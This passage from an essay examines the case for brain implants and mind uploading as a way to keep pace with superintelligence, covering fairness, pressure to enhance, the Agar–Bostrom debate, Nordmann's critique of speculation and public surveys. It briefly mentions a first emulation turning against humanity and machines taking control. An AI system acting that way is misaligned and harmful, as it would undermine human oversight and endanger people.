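Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy go further in *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) and call it inevitable that emulation will lead to superintelligence. They expect an uploaded person to have infallible memory and to process in a fraction of a second what takes us hours. That speed is possible, depending on the hardware, but emulation alone would not provide perfect memory, because a faithful emulation of someone who forgets names would forget them too. Thinking faster is also different from thinking better, since a mouse brain running at a million times its normal speed would still not understand algebra.

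Emulations might become extremely powerful, and people with ordinary brains would then need to keep pace with them. Feygin and colleagues worry that the first emulation could turn against humanity, so they want to choose the volunteer at least as carefully as NASA chose its early astronauts. Moravec argued that uploads could remain competitive with AI designed for computers only by becoming very unlike humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that uploading might provide time for other solutions without being one itself.

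The timing is at least as doubtful. *A Path to Human Autonomy* predicts a complete scan of a human brain's synapses by the mid-2030s and a working emulation perhaps two years later, but the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of 2125 for a human emulation. Shulman adds that partial knowledge of the brain's algorithms could help engineers build AGI before anyone had emulated a whole person, in which case the research would have helped the machines get ahead.

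The essay's optimism depends on AI speeding up the work. That possibility is the best reason to distrust forecasts based on past trends in neuroscience. AI already helps researchers trace neurons and decode speech, and a more capable system might design better electrodes or find a safer way to reach the cortex.

But Amdahl's law applies to research too. Suppose a new implant takes ten years to develop, and four of those go on surgery, recovery and watching for late complications. If AI reduced all the other work to nothing, the project would still take four years, so it would run only two and a half times faster. Better simulations might let regulators accept shorter trials, although they would have to be very good to predict how a scar will form around an electrode over several years. At the rate estimated in 2026, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would double twelve times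 in four years.

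## Fairness, pressure to enhance and the charge of speculation

Even an implant that helped people keep pace with machines would cause problems, because some people would get it before others and some would not want it. Critics have argued that it would divide people into ranks, put pressure on anyone who refused it, and take away things its users now value. Others think it is a mistake to spend much time on these questions while no such implant exists.

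### Who would get the upgrades

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. He argued that equal rights depend on a belief that all humans share an essence that matters more than their differences in colour, beauty or intelligence, and that people who made themselves superior might claim superior rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he had borrowed an image from Thomas Jefferson and asked what would happen to political rights if technology could breed some people with saddles on their backs and others with boots and spurs.

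The image fits genetic engineering better than implants, because children do not inherit implants. A family would keep its advantage only as long as it could afford new ones. Rich families are usually good at buying advantages for their children, though, so this difference is only somewhat reassuring.

James Hughes, the sociologist who predicted memory backups, replied to critics like Fukuyama in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He thinks rights belong to persons, meaning self-aware beings, whatever their species or abilities. He also wants governments to provide safe enhancements to everyone through public health care.

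His first point seems right as a claim about what people deserve, since a brilliant physicist has one vote like everyone else. But Fukuyama is partly worried about what people will believe. People have often denied rights to groups they considered inferior, on very poor evidence, and a large and real difference in ability might make that easier.

Public provision would help if the enhancement were cheap, like a vaccine, but brain surgery is expensive. If an implant and the operation cost $50,000, fitting America's roughly 260 million adults would cost $13 trillion, about two and a half times what the country spends on health care in a year. The country's roughly 4,000 neurosurgeons would need about 260 years to do the operations if each did one every working day and nothing else. Robots could shorten that, and a device that needed no surgery would avoid most of the problem. But the first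 devices would probably go to people who could pay, and those people could also afford the next version while everyone else waited for the first.

In her journal essay, Vita-More says that her case "includes everyone". She could mean that everyone needs a better brain or that everyone should get one. Only the second meaning would answer Fukuyama's objection. The Lifeboat plan lists "favorable social support systems" and "financial security" among the goals necessary for a long life, but neither version of the plan explains who would pay for the upgrades.

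Fairness also depends on who would benefit most. Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, suggest that enhancement might widen existing differences by helping able people most, or narrow them by helping less able people most. The memory implants described earlier point towards narrowing, because patients with poor recall gained far more than those with better recall. But a device that narrows differences among its users could still widen the gap between users and everyone else.

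In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 57% of American respondents thought widespread use of brain chips would increase the gap between people with higher and lower incomes, and 10% thought it would reduce it.

### The right to refuse and the cost of refusing

Many transhumanists answer worries about coercion by appealing to morphological freedom, the right to change one's own body or leave it as it is. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and transhumanist, gave the best-known defence of it in a 2001 essay. He treats it as a right against interference, so a government may neither stop a person from having an implant nor force her to have one. The right does not oblige anyone to pay for the implant, so Hughes's proposal for public provision needs a separate argument.

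Sandberg's right protects people from being ordered to enhance themselves, but not from competitive pressure to do so. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good at their jobs and want the same promotion, which is worth 10 points to each of them. Their chances are even, so each can expect 5 points on average. The money, pain and risk of getting an implant amount to a loss of 3 points. If only one of them gets an implant, that person is certain to win the promotion, but if both do, their chances are even again.

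| | Ben refuses | Ben gets the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 0, Ben 7 |
| Ana gets the implant | Ana 7, Ben 0 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

If Ben refuses the implant, Ana gets 7 points with one and 5 without. If Ben gets one, she gets 2 points with one and 0 without. She does better with the implant in both cases, and Ben faces the same choice, so both have surgery and end up with 2 points each. They would have had 5 each if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises without anyone violating Sandberg's right.

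In this example, the pressure exists whenever the implant's drawbacks amount to less than half the promotion's value. If they amounted to 6 points, Ana would do better to refuse it whether or not Ben got one. Safer and cheaper implants would therefore make the pressure worse, and so would public provision, although it is meant to make enhancement fairer.

An advocate can fairly object that the example leaves out any benefit apart from beating a rival. If a better memory were worth 4 points in itself, Ana and Ben would end up with 6 each, which is more than they started with. But suppose Ana hates the idea of brain surgery so much that having it would take 8 points from her. Once Ben has his implant, she can expect 1 point if she gets one too and 0 if she refuses. She would presumably give in, even though she would have had 5 points if implants didn't exist.

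The advocate might add that people already face this kind of pressure. Someone who refuses to learn to use a computer will lose jobs to people who can, and few would call that coercion. But a person can quit a computer course after a week, whereas an implant requires an operation that can cause bleeding and is hard to reverse.

A rule can remove the pressure, as doping bans try to do in sport. In the original example, both people would do better to refuse if the penalty were above 2 points. This could work within a profession or a country, but would be much harder between countries trying to outdo each other. Pew Research Center notes that some American states have already banned employers from requiring staff to have microchips or other implants. Such a law would stop Ana's employer from ordering her to have surgery, but not from promoting Ben. In the same survey, 60% of respondents thought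 that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread.

Competition from machines changes the result again. If an AI system will take the job whatever Ana and Ben do, each of them loses 3 points by getting an implant that has no other benefit, and nothing by refusing. They may not realise this until after the surgery.

### Agar and Bostrom on becoming posthuman

In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, which would raise important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He does not object to modest enhancement. He thinks much of what we value, including our relationships and achievements, is valuable to us because of the kind of beings we are, so a radically enhanced person might have good reason to stop caring about these things.

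She might also be delighted with the change, but Agar doesn't think this should reassure us. He illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with contented duplicates who recommend the change. The duplicates' satisfaction gives the remaining humans no reason to want to be replaced.

Nick Bostrom defended the opposite view in a 2008 essay, "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". He defines a posthuman as someone whose capacity for health, thought or emotion greatly exceeds what any current person could reach without new technology. He asks readers to imagine improving gradually, first with better health, then with a sharper mind and deeper enjoyment of music and friendship. Each step seems welcome, so stopping at the present human limit is hard to justify.

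The problem with enhancing people gradually is that each step may also change the person who judges the next one. Bostrom's "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" suggests a reply in its title. A ten-year-old may find adult pleasures dull, but nobody concludes that she should stay ten. The comparison is a good one, but children can ask adults, who remember being children, what they gained and lost by growing up, and there are no posthumans for us to ask.

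Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord also proposed a "reversal test" for people who oppose raising human intelligence. If they think lowering it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is about right. Otherwise they may just prefer whatever already exists. Agar can answer that people have built their friendships, games and ambitions around the present level, which is a reason to be careful about moving far in either direction, even if that level is not the best on any scale.

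The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejects the test as a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement. In *If and Then* (2007), he argues that we cannot say clearly what an improved human being would be. He asks whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of them might start fighting. He thinks that because nobody can answer, advocates pick out single functions and promise more of each. This is a fair criticism of plans for a better kind of person, but it has little force against modest repairs, because a man who keeps forgetting his neighbours' names knows what he would gain from remembering them.

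Agar's argument therefore applies to Vita-More's aim of competing with superintelligence, because keeping up with it would take radical enhancement, but not to her aim of a healthy brain in old age. The Lifeboat plan is for a brain with "great wit, endless understanding and compassion", and it rests on the unsupported assumption that these qualities would survive the competition.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

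Nordmann mainly objects to how people begin such debates. They typically introduce a technology that might be possible one day, then, in the second half of the same sentence, treat it as inevitable and demand a response now. He calls this the "if and then" syndrome.

His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some campaigners skip the question of whether the treatment is possible and conclude that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

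Nordmann contrasts this with the response to global warming, where people first examined the evidence that the danger was real and then looked for ways to reduce it. He also regards ethical attention as scarce, and thinks that imaginary mind-machine links divert it from deep brain stimulation, which already alters patients' moods and movements.

One of his targets is the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which set up the task force that Vita-More wrote for. Her essay has the structure he describes. She argues that if superintelligence arrives and engineers learn to upgrade brains, people will have a reason to consider an upgrade. She concedes that superintelligence is not yet a threat and doesn't show that the upgrades are possible, but she still concludes that someone must start convincing society now.

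The Lifeboat version turns this duty into a sales plan. The first opportunity it lists is a marketing campaign to "booster the need for better cognitive abilities for humans", and its list of threats includes a "strong emotional reaction to change". Public alarm could be a sensible reaction to the idea of becoming something more than human. A company might treat it as an obstacle to selling a product, but Vita-More had no product. She mentions a debate about the morality of tampering with the human condition, but only as something that could affect the enterprise, and she doesn't try to answer the critics.

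The business language is partly a joke. The campaign is also partly aimed at people who want to live past 100, who have good reason to think about their brains.

Other transhumanists made serious plans for publicity. Nordmann cites the World Transhumanist Association's "Campaign for a Future Friendly Culture", which promoted transhumanist artists, film-makers and game designers and encouraged what it called balanced and constructive portrayals of enhancement. The association later became Humanity+, which Vita-More went on to lead.

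Stories may well make people more comfortable with enhancement. In two laboratory studies with 203 and 197 participants, Grinschgl and colleagues found that people with a greater interest in science fiction were more willing to enhance their own cognition. The effect was small, and it is unclear whether science fiction persuaded people or appealed to those who already liked the idea of enhancement. Familiarity with a technology is also not evidence that it is feasible.

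Nordmann thinks imaginary technologies can help people work out what they value, provided nobody mistakes them for forecasts, so he does not want to ban speculation. Primo Posthuman, Vita-More's mock advertisement for a future body, easily meets that condition, but her plan to convince society does not.

### Preparing for a technology that may not come

The usual reply to Nordmann is that people have to prepare before the technology arrives. As David Collingridge argued in 1980, nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is new, and by the time the harm is obvious, the technology is hard to change. Chile, for example, acted early by adopting protection for brain data before brain devices were common.

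Developments since 2007 partly support both sides. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which record that patients' communication speeds had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later. According to the minutes, patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann saw no trend leading from spelling devices to communication at that speed.

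The forecast was too early but closer to the truth than Nordmann's scepticism suggested, since speech implants now reach about a third of conversational speed. His distinction between reading thoughts and controlling a machine has held up better, because those implants decode attempted movements.

Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for writing in 2006 that it was a big assumption to rule out human-level AI by 2050. He thought Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as a reason to take the possibility seriously. Now that AI systems can complete tasks that take skilled people many hours, Bostrom's advice looks much better than Nordmann's.

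Vita-More's argument, however, holds only if both of its conditions are met. Superintelligence looks far more likely than it did in 2006, but there is still no prospect of an implant that could let a healthy person keep up with it. The increased likelihood of superintelligence is a good reason to prepare for it, but a weak reason to prepare people for implants that might never let them keep up.

Preparing for brain implants is also different from persuading people to want them. A law that protects brain data is useful even if few people ever have implants, because headsets already collect such data. A campaign to make people want implants achieves nothing unless someone can supply implants worth having, and if someone can, the campaign makes people less likely to decide carefully.

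The same urgency now helps companies raise money. Neuralink's mission includes a promise to "unlock human potential tomorrow", as Pew Research Center noted after the company's first human implant. Merge Labs found its investors while one of its founders was calling a brain device as important as AGI. The argument appeals to investors, or at least doesn't put them off. Their investment is poor evidence that enhancement will work, because they can make money from a medical implant even if humans never merge with AI, and because a claim that time is running out helps raise money whether or not it is true.

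But the money does change how Nordmann's criticism applies. He says critics can examine the visions behind research that is already funded, without guessing which futures are plausible. Work on merging people with machines is now funded, so the idea deserves scrutiny even from people who think it will fail. Funding can also help a forecast come true. Nordmann accepts that Moore's law, which predicted steady growth in the power of computer chips, held partly because the industry used it as a plan. Funding will probably improve electrodes, but it won't make biological thought any faster.

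### What surveys have found

In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked 5,107 American adults about brain chips, half of a panel of 10,260 recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Pew's *Topline* (2022) shows that respondents first read that companies might one day surgically implant chips in people's brains to help them think faster. They then said whether widespread use of implants "allowing people to far more quickly and accurately process information" would be good or bad for society. A majority, 56%, called it a bad idea, 13% called it a good one, and 31% were not sure. When Pew asked whether they would personally want such a chip, 20% said they definitely or probably would and 78% said they would not.

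Most respondents (62%) had heard nothing at all about such implants. When asked to choose between two descriptions, 63% said the idea was "meddling with nature" and crossed a line, while 35% saw it as part of the usual human effort to improve.

The answers depended heavily on what the chip was for:

| Use of a brain chip | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping paralysed people move | 77% | 8% | 14% |
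| Treating age-related mental decline | 64% | 13% | 21% |
| Turning thoughts into text without speaking | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | 31% |

Vita-More proposes both an implant for an ageing memory, which most Americans would support, and a direct link to the network, which far fewer would support.

Surgery may be a large part of what puts people off brain chips. Of those asked about the chips, 53% said they would find them more acceptable if no surgery was necessary. Pew also asked the whole panel, without mentioning a chip, about new techniques that would let some people process information far more quickly and accurately, and 47% were excited while 23% were concerned. The two questions differ in other ways, so the chip may not explain the whole difference in responses.

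News of the first Neuralink implant in January 2024 does not seem to have won many people over. In July 2024, YouGov's *Computer chip technology* found that 20% of respondents across 17 markets would consider having a chip in their brain. Each market's sample had between 500 and 2,002 people. Among Americans, 76% would not consider it, which is close to Pew's earlier figure, although the questions differed.

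More recent research also finds more support for restoring movement than for changing the mind. *Public perceptions of neurotechnologies used to target mood* (2025) surveyed 1,052 Americans, who rated devices that treat movement disorders as more acceptable than those that treat mood or memory. Grinschgl and colleagues found that people were much more willing to improve their minds through training than through low-effort methods such as drugs or implants.

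Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, tried to explain such preferences. In two experiments, with 1,142 and 1,201 people in Germany, they showed descriptions or videos of brain-computer interfaces and varied what the device did or who used it. These differences affected people's willingness to use a device themselves, and in the statistical model, how moral they thought its use was explained the entire effect. If that is right, a marketing campaign that promised only better performance would be less likely to succeed. But participants reported both their moral judgement and their willingness, so some may have disliked a device first and found moral reasons afterwards. Some members of the team work for Volkswagen, and the second experiment was about drivers.

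The most favourable recent figures come from a survey of 500 American consumers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It found that 39% were interested in brain sensing without surgery for sleep, focus or mood, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices for Sleep* (2026). A headband that tracks sleep is very different from an implant, so this result does not contradict the other surveys.

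Pew's questions about brain chips did not mention superintelligence, so the answers don't show how people would respond to Vita-More's main argument. Someone who would refuse a chip that helped her think faster might accept one if she believed that machines would otherwise take control, though she might also ask why nobody was stopping the machines.
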